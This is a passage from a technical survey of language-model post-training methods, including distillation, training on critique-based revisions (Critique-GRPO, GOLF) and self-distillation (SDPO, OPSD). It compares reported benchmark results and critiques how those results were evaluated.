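Suppose reinforcement learning raised a weak teacher's probability for a good token from 0.3 to 0.6, and the stronger student already gives it 0.9. Ordinary distillation scores the token log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41, which makes the student worse. Scoring it by the change in the teacher gives log(0.6/0.3) = +0.69, which still favours the token. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

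With JustRL-1.5B and its predecessor as the teacher pair, R1-Distill-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, whereas imitating JustRL-1.5B directly had lowered it. Qwen3-4B, which started more than 20 points above the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight processors. Feng and colleagues say that another group needed 32 processors for at least a week, or more than 150 times the processor time, to get a comparable result on that model with reinforcement learning. That comparison leaves out the processor time used to train the small teacher with reinforcement learning. The method also requires both versions of the teacher, and developers often publish only the final one.

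Reinforcement learning after distillation is the most direct way for a student to surpass its teacher, because a checker can reward a correct answer that the teacher would never have found. JustRL-1.5B started from a distilled model, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. The Qwen3 model that went from 55.0% to 67.6% had also been distilled first. However, both models were distilled by SFT on the teacher's solutions, and neither result shows how much reinforcement learning adds after on-policy distillation, or whether it takes the student past its original teacher. The gain may be much smaller if the teacher has already been through similar training. The teacher used by Yang, Liu and colleagues had, and it gained 0.9 points from 100 more steps.

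The order of the two stages also matters. When Li and colleagues distilled JustRL-1.5B from teachers that lacked its reinforcement learning, including one that scored higher, it immediately lost the gains from that training. A developer who distils after reinforcement learning therefore needs a teacher with the same gains, or a way to reward the student for keeping them.

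## Training on attempts revised after a critique

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can assign a probability to every token the student writes. A critic only has to read the student's attempt and comment on it, so it can be a person or a model that returns only text. The difficulty is turning the comment into a training update. One solution is to have the student revise its attempt using the comment, then train it to write the revised solution from the problem alone.

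The earlier algebra problem shows the steps:

1. The policy tries to solve 5(x − 3) = 2x + 6 and reaches x = −3.
2. A critic points out the mistake in the third line.
3. The policy reads the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution that ends in x = 7.
4. A checker scores both solutions.
5. The update raises the probability of the new solution given the problem alone.

The final step leaves out the critique because people want a correct answer on the first try and usually have no critique to offer. The revision must also make sense without the critique, so Song and colleagues prompt the policy to write a fresh solution that mentions neither the earlier attempt nor the critique.

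The approach goes back to imitation learning from language feedback, which *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer et al., 2023) proposed and tested on text summarisation. The model writes several revisions based on written feedback, a selection step picks the one that best incorporates the feedback, and SFT trains the model to produce that revision from the original input. On problems with a checkable answer, this becomes SFT on the revisions that pass. The model then learns nothing from failed revisions, and correct revisions get equal weight whether the model usually solves the problem or always fails it.

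### Better revisions, same first attempts

Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. The obvious method is to treat the attempt and the revision as two turns of one task and use GRPO to maximise their total reward. Song and colleagues found that this mostly teaches the policy to revise. GRPO rewards the revision's tokens in a context that contains the critique, so the update makes them more likely in that context. It also credits the first attempt with the revision's reward, so even a wrong attempt gets some credit if it is easy to correct.

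The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. One task was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which the solver works out which of five people always tell the truth and which always lie. After two-turn training, the policy solved 63.6% of puzzles on its second attempt, which followed a critique. It solved 35.2% on its first attempt, slightly fewer than the 37.3% solved by a policy that GRPO had trained on single attempts. In Shortest Path, which involves finding a route through a grid, the policy solved 83.6% on its second attempt and 38.4% on its first. The policy trained on single attempts solved 38.5%.

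The one large exception was Binary Matrix, where the solver computes each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Two-turn training reached 95.0% on first attempts, compared with 12.5% for single-attempt training. Skill at revising can therefore carry over to the first attempt, but the objective doesn't require it to.

### The baseline for a revision

Song and colleagues' self-distillation method trains the first attempt directly. Call the problem x₀, the longer prompt with the attempt and critique x₁, and the revision y₁. The policy writes y₁ after reading x₁, but the update is

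A × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

Here ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the change in the model's parameters that makes the revision more probable given the problem alone, and A is the advantage. The method adds this term to ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning, so the policy also keeps getting better at revising.

The advantage needs a baseline, and GRPO would normally use the average reward of the group's revisions. With this baseline, a group whose revisions all succeed produces no update, even if the policy's first attempts nearly always fail. This happens more often as the critiques improve. If each revision succeeds 95% of the time, all eight in a group succeed with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

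Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. The table compares the two baselines for a problem where one of the eight first attempts was right, so the first-attempt baseline is 0.125.

| Correct revisions in the group | Chance | Advantages with the revisions' average | Advantages with the first attempts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 66% | 0 for all | +0.875 for all |
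| 7 of 8 | 28% | +0.125 if correct, −0.875 if wrong | +0.875 if correct, −0.125 if wrong |
| 6 of 8 | 5% | +0.25 if correct, −0.75 if wrong | +0.875 if correct, −0.125 if wrong |

The first-attempt baseline is the share b of first attempts that succeed. Each correct revision gets a weight of 1 − b and each wrong one −b, so correct revisions count less as first attempts improve. On a problem that the policy always fails, b is zero, so wrong revisions have no effect and the update is the same as in imitation learning from language feedback. The two methods differ only on problems that the policy sometimes solves. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the first-attempt baseline led to better scores than using the revisions' average as the baseline or simply imitating correct revisions.

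The update also leaves out the usual correction for off-policy text. The policy wrote the revision after seeing a critique, so strict importance sampling would multiply the update by π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁). On AIME 2024 problems, Song and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.13 per token between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Over a whole solution the gap averaged 142, which is a factor of more than 10⁶¹. Weights of that size make training useless, and it remained unstable with two ways of clipping them. Dropping the correction biases the update towards the revisions, so the policy no longer moves exactly in the direction that most improves its first attempts. In these experiments, that bias did less harm than the noise from the importance weights.

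### Learning to predict the critique

Self-distillation uses the critique only to get a better solution. Song and colleagues' other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy on the critique's own words. The policy sees the problem and its attempt, and learns by SFT to write what the critic wrote:

loss = − log π(critique | problem, attempt)

This loss is added, with a weight of 0.2, to two-turn reinforcement learning. It doesn't involve the revision, so it isn't obvious why it should improve first attempts. The proposed explanation is that it lets the policy learn from failures. If a share ε of attempts succeed, an update based on rewards has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most √ε per attempt, and estimating even one component of the right direction takes on the order of 1/ε attempts. A critique of a failed attempt provides a training target for each of its tokens. Song and colleagues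 prove, for a simplified model early in training, that predicting critiques changes internal features that sparse rewards barely affect, but they don't prove that those changes raise the reward.

A policy trained this way can also critique and revise its own attempts at test time. With up to five rounds of this, it improved more than policies trained on rewards alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

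Wang, Yue and Chen proposed critique fine-tuning in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025). It trains a model only to criticise stored answers, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Critique fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average score from 32.0% to 34.8%, compared with 33.0% for SFT on expert solutions and 41.2% for GRPO. On Qwen3-8B it reached 54.2%, below SFT at 56.3% and GRPO at 63.8%. Learning to write critiques seems much more useful alongside reinforcement learning than in place of it.

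### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

All scores below are percentages for first attempts, made without a critique. The mathematics rows are labelled with the problem set used in training. DAPO-17K is a collection of competition problems released with the DAPO algorithm, and DeepMath is a larger, generally harder set.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
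|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO-17K) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO-17K) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

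The largest gain over single-attempt GRPO on AIME 2024 is three points, which is less than one more problem solved out of 30. The gains on MATH500 are real but modest, between about 2 and 8 points.

Song and colleagues attribute the contrast to the match between training and test. One program generated both the training puzzles and the 200 test puzzles for each task, whereas MATH500 differs from both mathematics training sets. The puzzles were also unusually difficult for GRPO. In Shortest Path, the policy trained on rewards alone came to answer "infeasible" for every grid. If it was still doing so at the end, its 38.5% is the share of grids with no route. A critique that points to an open square immediately moves a policy away from this answer. The puzzle results are therefore most informative about cases in which ordinary exploration has stalled.

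The same methods also scored highest on creative writing, as judged by a model. On the LitBench stories, self-distillation scored 8.8 out of 10 and single-attempt GRPO scored 6.8. However, Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt without changing the model's weights, reached 8.3, so much of that gain didn't require training.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a single sentence stating only whether the policy's previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. The policy evidently needs some information about its error beyond the fact that it made one.

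### Adding a revision to the GRPO group

Critique-GRPO, a method from Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026), adds revised attempts to GRPO training much as LUFFY adds expert demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with GRPO and found that it still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. They then gave the model three kinds of feedback on those failures and asked it to try again.

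| Feedback on a failed attempt | Revisions that were correct | Problems solved by at least one revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step critique by GPT-4o | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The first row is a control for simply trying again, and it shows that luck accounts for little of the effect. More surprisingly, the right answer did not help without an explanation.

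During training, the policy makes seven attempts at a problem. If all seven fail, it revises them using critiques. The method then adds one revision to the group, choosing a correct one if there is one. If no revision is correct, the policy still learns nothing from the group. The method calculates advantages as Prefix-RFT does, without dividing by the standard deviation. The update treats the revision as an answer to the problem alone and applies LUFFY's shaping function to give unlikely tokens more weight.

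Zhang and colleagues varied the ratio of attempts to revisions in each group and found that seven to one was the most stable. With more revisions per group, the policy's predictions grew erratic late in training and its scores fell.

With GPT-4o as critic, Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% on the eight tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 68.3% with Qwen3-8B. The fairest comparison is with Dr. GRPO, which also uses a simpler advantage calculation and no KL penalty. Dr. GRPO averaged 42.7% and 64.5%, which is 4.4 and 3.8 points lower. Critique-GRPO used only 2% and 6.5% more processor time than GRPO, but those figures can't include GPT-4o's computation, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

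Most of those gains come from two very small tests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the score on AMC 2023 rose from 40.0% to 62.5%, a gain of nine problems out of 40, and the score on AIME 2024 rose by two problems out of 30. The average gain across the other six tests was 1.0 point, and for Qwen3-8B it was 1.7. The ablation results also depend heavily on a small test. Adding a random revision to the group added 0.6 points, preferring correct revisions added another 0.7, and the shaping function added 3.1, but seven AMC problems account for 2.2 of those 3.1 points.

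### Learning from the whole group's failures

Critique-GRPO revises each failed attempt separately. GOLF, the method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), puts all of a group's failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt, because one attempt may contain an idea that another lacks. It then samples a second group of solutions from that prompt. If every original attempt failed, one correct solution from the second group replaces a failed attempt, and the update uses the same shaping function as Critique-GRPO. GOLF also applies GRPO to the second group, so the policy gets better at combining and correcting attempts and produces better solutions to learn from.

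Huang and colleagues tested GOLF on chat, instruction-following and creative writing, with Qwen3-235B as the critic in training and GPT-4o as the judge afterwards.

| Average of six scores | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| GRPO with pairwise comparisons | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Critique-GRPO | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

On these open-ended tasks, Critique-GRPO barely improves on GRPO with the same kind of reward, so the benefit appears only when the policy can see several attempts at once. The size of that benefit for Llama is uncertain. Nearly half of GOLF's 9.3-point lead over Critique-GRPO comes from one score, its 69.7% length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval. Elsewhere in the paper, GOLF's final lead over pairwise GRPO on AlpacaEval is 12.7%, which is hard to reconcile with win rates of 69.7% for GOLF and 43.2% for pairwise GRPO.

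GOLF matched the final scores of pairwise GRPO in about 2.2 times fewer training steps, but most of that saving disappears when counted in rollouts, because GOLF samples two groups per problem and GRPO samples one.

### Revisions or expert solutions

The main difference between Critique-GRPO and LUFFY is that the policy writes the eighth solution in the group in Critique-GRPO, by revising its own attempt, while an expert writes it in LUFFY. A revision is closer to what the policy would normally write, and it doesn't require the developer to have a stock of worked solutions. An expert solution is more likely to be sound, and it is available even when the policy can't follow the critique.

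Zhang and colleagues compared Critique-GRPO only with plain SFT on expert solutions, and it won by 14 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 12 on Qwen3-8B. That SFT baseline looks weak, because it improved Qwen2.5-7B-Base by only one point and halved the model's score on AIME 2024. Work on mixed methods has also been found to use faulty SFT baselines, so a wide margin over plain SFT is poor evidence that revisions are better than demonstrations.

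A rough comparison across papers is less favourable to revisions. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Limozin and colleagues used.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-GRPO on 4,000 problems | 84.2 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, with the software bugs | 85.9 | 50.4 | 25.8 |

SFT scored about the same as Critique-GRPO even before Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs and added a GRPO stage, which together raised SFT's average considerably. But Critique-GRPO used less than a tenth as many problems and no long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The papers also sampled answers differently.

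Zhang and colleagues report that when the critiques included expert solutions, the policy tended to write the conclusion and the correct answer without the reasoning that leads to them. Including the solutions therefore did not combine the advantages of critiques and expert solutions.

### How much comes from the critic

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the critic had about 29 times as many parameters as the policy, so the gains might come from indirectly distilling the critic into the policy. Song and colleagues instructed the critic to give hints, but its critiques sometimes contain the solution. In one Shortest Path example, the critique lists every square on the route, and the revision converts that list into moves. In a mathematics example, the critique gives the correct sum.

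The critic's knowledge doesn't fully explain the gains. Before training, a critique raised Llama's accuracy on Knights and Knaves only from 5.8% to 11.9% and made no difference on Shortest Path. The policy had to learn to use the critic's advice, and after training it solved new puzzles without any. But the test with one-sentence feedback shows that the advice mattered, and Song and colleagues did not test a weaker critic or compare their methods with training on the critic's own solutions. Their results therefore don't show how much the policy learned from its own mistakes and how much from the critic's knowledge.

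Zhang and colleagues varied the critic. The table gives the gain over Dr. GRPO in points, both on all eight tests and on the six other than AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

| Source of the critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, eight tests | Six tests | Qwen3-8B, eight tests | Six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" only | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| "Incorrect", with the right answer | +2.6 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
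| GPT-4o | +4.4 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | +4.1 | +1.2 | – | – |
| DeepCritic-7B | +5.3 | +2.1 | – | – |
| The policy itself, shown the right answer | – | – | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| The policy itself, without the answer | – | – | +1.6 | +1.3 |

On the six larger tests, feedback without an explanation did little or nothing to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which agrees with Song and colleagues' result. The explanation didn't have to come from a stronger model to help. Critiques from DeepCritic-7B, a small model trained to write them, helped at least as much as GPT-4o's, and Qwen3-8B learned as much from its own critiques as from GPT-4o's. Differences of a point or so could be chance, but these figures don't suggest that a larger critic helps more.

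GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B both worked with an answer key. The prompt for GPT-4o includes the correct answer, and the critic had to try again whenever its verdict disagreed with the checker. Knowing the answer makes a critic's work much easier, because the model can look for the point where the attempt departs from it. Without the key, Qwen3-8B's gain fell from 3.7 points to 1.6 on the eight tests, though it fell much less on the six larger ones. In that run the model also judged its own answers, so part of the drop may come from less reliable rewards.

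The answer key also creates a risk, because the policy may use a leaked answer without learning how to derive it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a successful revision by Qwen3-8B, on a problem about a sphere inside a cone. The critique ends with the correct cosine, 7/25. The revision repeats the original mistake and finds that the tangent of half the angle is 1, which would make the cosine 0. It then puts 3/4 into the formula without explanation and gets 7/25. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves example, the revision includes a plan to test for contradictions but gives the right answer without any tests. A checker that grades only final answers rewards both revisions, and training on them would teach the policy to write such solutions on its first attempt.

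Leaks of this kind probably don't explain most of the gain, because Qwen2.5-7B-Base almost never produced a correct revision when it was given the answer without an explanation. They are still a reason for developers to read a sample of the revisions before training on them.

### Larger and stronger models

Song and colleagues trained a single model with 8 billion parameters, while Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 32 billion. Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6% after Critique-GRPO with GPT-4o as critic, compared with 73.7% after GRPO. Excluding the two small tests, the gain was still 3.1 points. The baseline was ordinary GRPO rather than Dr. GRPO, which made a difference of 1.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.7 on Qwen3-8B. Even allowing for that difference, the benefit did not shrink with model size.

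A model's strength relative to its training problems may matter more than its size. After GRPO, critiques made 55% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's persistent failures solvable, or about 16% of its training problems. Qwen3-8B had failed only 3.75% of the same problems in all four attempts, and critiques made a fifth of those solvable, or less than 1% of the total. GOLF's advantage over Critique-GRPO was also smaller on the stronger Qwen3-8B (2.3 points) than on Llama (9.3 points). A developer with a strong model would need harder problems for critiques to help much, and the critic is more likely to be wrong on those.

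The strongest models have no superior critic to learn from, so the runs most relevant to them are those in which Qwen3-8B criticised its own attempts. These runs suggest that such models could still gain from critiques in mathematics and programming, where answer keys and tests exist, but they are weaker evidence for tasks without an answer key. Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, write revisions for Qwen3-8B to learn from, after showing it the right answers. Qwen3-8B then averaged 65.6%, which was 1.1 points above Dr. GRPO and 2.6 points below what it achieved with its own critiques and revisions.

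## Using the same model, given feedback, as its own teacher

Learning from revised attempts requires the model to write a second solution and then train on all of it. Another group of methods skips the revision. The policy makes an attempt, then recomputes its token probabilities for that same attempt with an error message, a critique or a correct solution added to the prompt. The added information makes some of the attempt's tokens less probable and some alternatives more probable, and the policy is trained to match those changes. This is on-policy distillation with the same model as student and teacher, so it doesn't need a stronger model. Two papers reported good results with it in January 2026, but later work found that much of the gain either disappeared on unseen problems or had little to do with the added information.

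### Rereading an attempt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO, short for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. It works as follows:

1. The policy makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The environment returns some output for each attempt, such as a runtime error or a failed test.
3. The software builds a second prompt from the problem, the feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. The feedback can be the environment's output, a correct attempt from the same group, or both.
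4. The software puts the original attempt after this prompt, and the model computes a probability for every token in it. The model writes nothing new, so this takes a single pass.
5. The update pulls the policy's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The student is the policy reading the problem alone, and the teacher is the same policy reading the feedback too. Let p(v) be the student's probability for a possible next token v, and q(v) the teacher's. The loss at that position is the reverse KL:

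loss = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

The update treats q as fixed. Differentiating the loss gives two sums:

Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v)) ∇ log p(v) + Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v)

The second sum is the change in the total probability of all tokens, which is always 1, so it equals zero. Training moves against the gradient, which turns the fraction in the first sum upside down:

update = Σ p(v) A(v) ∇ log p(v), where A(v) = log (q(v) / p(v))

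This is a reinforcement learning update whose advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Suppose the student in the algebra problem has written "3x =" and gives a probability of 0.6 to the wrong token, "−9", and 0.05 to the right one, "21". After reading the feedback that line 3 subtracts 15 from the right-hand side, the same model, as the teacher, gives them 0.2 and 0.4.

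| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Push on the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "−9" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.35 |
| "21" | 0.05 | 0.40 | +2.08 | +0.13 |
| All others together | 0.35 | 0.40 | +0.13 | +0.22 |

A token's raw score is the number the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. The push on it is p(v) times the difference between A(v) and the average advantage, which is −0.51 here. The right token has by far the largest advantage but gets a small push, as happens in any on-policy distillation when the student gives a token a low probability. GRPO would give every token in this failed attempt an advantage of −0.58 and would assign none to "21". SDPO computes advantages for the student's 100 most probable tokens at each position, so "21" gets a push even though the policy never wrote it.

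In practice, Hübotter and colleagues replace the reverse KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, to make training more stable. They also smooth the teacher so that it follows the student slowly. With a teacher that changed as fast as the student, accuracy on programming problems peaked at 36.1% before training diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.6% with the best smoothed teacher.

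### The gains first reported

The main test of SDPO was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO, against 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to reach GRPO's final score. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SFT on correct solutions that the model wrote after reading the feedback, which is close to training on revisions. This reached 42.7%, so rereading appeared to raise the score about six points more than copying revisions did.

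Both kinds of feedback seemed to help. After 60 steps, the score was 39.9% with the environment's output alone, 42.6% with a correct attempt alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the original attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to repeat that attempt. The benefit also depended on the model. SDPO was only slightly ahead of GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models, and behind it on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

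On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct attempt from the same group, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long, which Hübotter and colleagues counted as an advantage. In their example, GRPO's answer to a chemistry question contains "Wait" 25 times and is wrong, while SDPO's answer is correct and a seventh as long.

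*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026) introduces On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which shows the teacher a complete reference solution from a data set. The prompt asks the teacher to understand the solution and then solve the problem in its own way, but the teacher never generates any text. The teacher stays frozen at its initial state, and the loss is the forward KL over the whole vocabulary. Stylistic words, such as reasoning connectives, produced larger gaps between teacher and student than mathematical tokens did, so Zhao and colleagues cap how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss.

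The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| SFT on the reference solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| OPSD, after 100 steps | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| OPSD, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Only the smallest model gained much. The best checkpoints were chosen by their scores on the tests themselves, apparently for each test separately, and without that selection OPSD falls slightly behind GRPO's best on the two larger models. OPSD's clearest advantage was that it generated fewer tokens in training, with one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, compared with GRPO's eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each.

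### A hint at one faulty turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a narrower use in a commercial product. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is the model that operates Cursor's programming tool. A single rollout can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets a "Tool not found" error and continues, and that one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward.

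For such a case, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. A KL loss then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only. The ordinary reinforcement learning objective still covers the whole rollout. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication. Composer 2.5 shows that the method can be part of a large training run, but Cursor gives no figure for how much it helped.

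### Testing SDPO on unseen problems

SDPO's programming result had a serious flaw because the model was trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues split the problems in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. They ran 200 steps with four random seeds and otherwise followed the original set-up. The figures are changes in percentage points.

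| Model | SDPO: training problems, new tests | SDPO: unseen problems | GRPO: unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

With SDPO, the model learned to write programs that passed tests it had not trained on, but only for problems it had practised. Hiding tests is a weak check for memorisation, because a program that passes half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the rest. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem after SDPO than after GRPO, as would be expected if it were memorising solutions.

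The length of training also mattered. After 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, SDPO was still ahead of GRPO on the training problems. On both Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. On Olmo, SDPO kept its lead on the training problems but lost almost ten points on the other problems.

The original study did keep its training and test questions apart in science and tool use. On these tasks, Adhinarta and colleagues found the two methods about level, averaging 66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO across five subjects. *TISD* (2026) reports a similarly close result in a separate run on four sciences, at 72.7% to 71.4%. The gaps were larger in some individual subjects, with SDPO ahead in chemistry (77.7% to 68.9%) and behind in tool use (53.5% to 66.3%).

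SDPO and GRPO differed more in subjects the model had not trained on. Training on any one science with SDPO lowered the average score in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. After training on physics with SDPO, Qwen3-8B fell from 57.9% to 12.5% on tool use. After training on tool use, however, SDPO raised scores in the other subjects by 0.9 points, while GRPO lowered them by 2.1.

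### Taking the reference solution away

If OPSD works because the teacher can read the solution, then a teacher given no solution, or the solution to a different problem, should work less well. Adhinarta and colleagues tested both. Qwen3 models can either write long working before an answer ("thinking on") or answer directly ("thinking off"). In the original experiments, Zhao and colleagues had turned thinking on for the teacher and off for the student, and Adhinarta and colleagues varied this difference too.

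These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on the three mathematics competitions.

| Training | Solution shown to the teacher | Tested with thinking on | Tested with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| GRPO, thinking off | – | 64.3 | 23.7 |
| SFT | – | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| OPSD, teacher thinking | The right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| OPSD, teacher thinking | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| OPSD, teacher thinking | Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 |
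| OPSD, teacher not thinking | The right one | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| OPSD, teacher not thinking | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| OPSD, teacher not thinking | Another problem's | 64.9 | 19.1 |

With thinking on, every version of OPSD gains about two points, regardless of what the teacher reads. With thinking off, the gains are large but come from the teacher's mode, because the student learns to write long working in the mode meant to skip it. In up to 69.9% of its answers, the student also writes the marker that closes a thinking section, though it never opened one. Plain SFT on the reference solutions teaches this better than any version of OPSD.

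On the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, removing the solution from the teacher's prompt did lower accuracy, by 2.1 points with a thinking teacher and 4.4 with a non-thinking one (both tested with thinking on). Replacing it with another problem's solution lowered accuracy by less than a point or not at all. So the small model seems to have benefited from having some worked solution in the prompt, but not from the information that solution gave about the problem.

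### Does the update point the right way?

Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that if the feedback turned the model into an ideal teacher, meaning the best policy close to the current one, distilling it would move the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning. To see how far real teachers are from this ideal, they compared the direction of each method's first update with that of the GRPO update computed on held-out problems. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

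For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, GRPO with thinking off scored +0.12, and the six versions of OPSD scored between −0.16 and −0.17. In programming, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO scored −0.17. The self-distillation updates were almost identical across seeds, while GRPO's were noisy. Self-distillation therefore gave a steady signal, as promised, but it led these models away from higher reward on new problems.

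This evidence is weaker than the accuracy figures because it describes only a very small first step, and because the errors are too large to separate the methods for Qwen3-14B in programming and Olmo in mathematics. SFT also scored −0.08 but still raised accuracy by 30 points with thinking off, so a negative score doesn't mean training will fail.

The study has other limits, several of which the paper lists. It covers only two model families, the two original recipes rather than newer variants, and tasks with checkable answers. Splitting LiveCodeBench also left only about 65 problems for training, which is very little for any method and may have made SDPO's memorising worse. GRPO's gain of 3.7 points on the other half was modest too, amounting to two or three problems. The small training set can't fully explain SDPO's failure, though, because SDPO has also failed after training on 14,000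 problems.

### A teacher that already has the answer

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), who in March had pointed out the overlap in SDPO's programming test, ran that larger experiment in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Their explanation for the failures begins with how a model writes when it can see the solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

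| In the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Problem and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Problem and full solution with its working | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A teacher model that is given the solution doesn't need to try an idea, check it and backtrack. It therefore assigns low probability to "wait" and high probability to continuing the same line of reasoning, and the student learns to do the same. But the student has to work without the solution, so when its first idea is wrong, it no longer does the checking that would have revealed the error.

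Kim and colleagues checked this in three ways. First, they ran SFT on 800 correct answers that the model had written with the solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on the same number of correct answers written without the solution lowered the score only to 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reported a similar fall, from 50% to 30%, in an earlier experiment with a single attempt per problem, after training a model on its own solutions with expressions of doubt suppressed.

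Second, they trained the model with SDPO on the 14,000 problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% when the teacher read the full solution, and by less when it read only the final write-up. GRPO raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%.

The third experiment comes closest to isolating the cause. It used ordinary GRPO with no teacher, but gave each of ten words that express doubt an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct attempts. Answers got shorter and accuracy fell, so suppressing doubt is enough to reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell less than with SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the ten words miss many expressions of doubt, but there may also be other causes.

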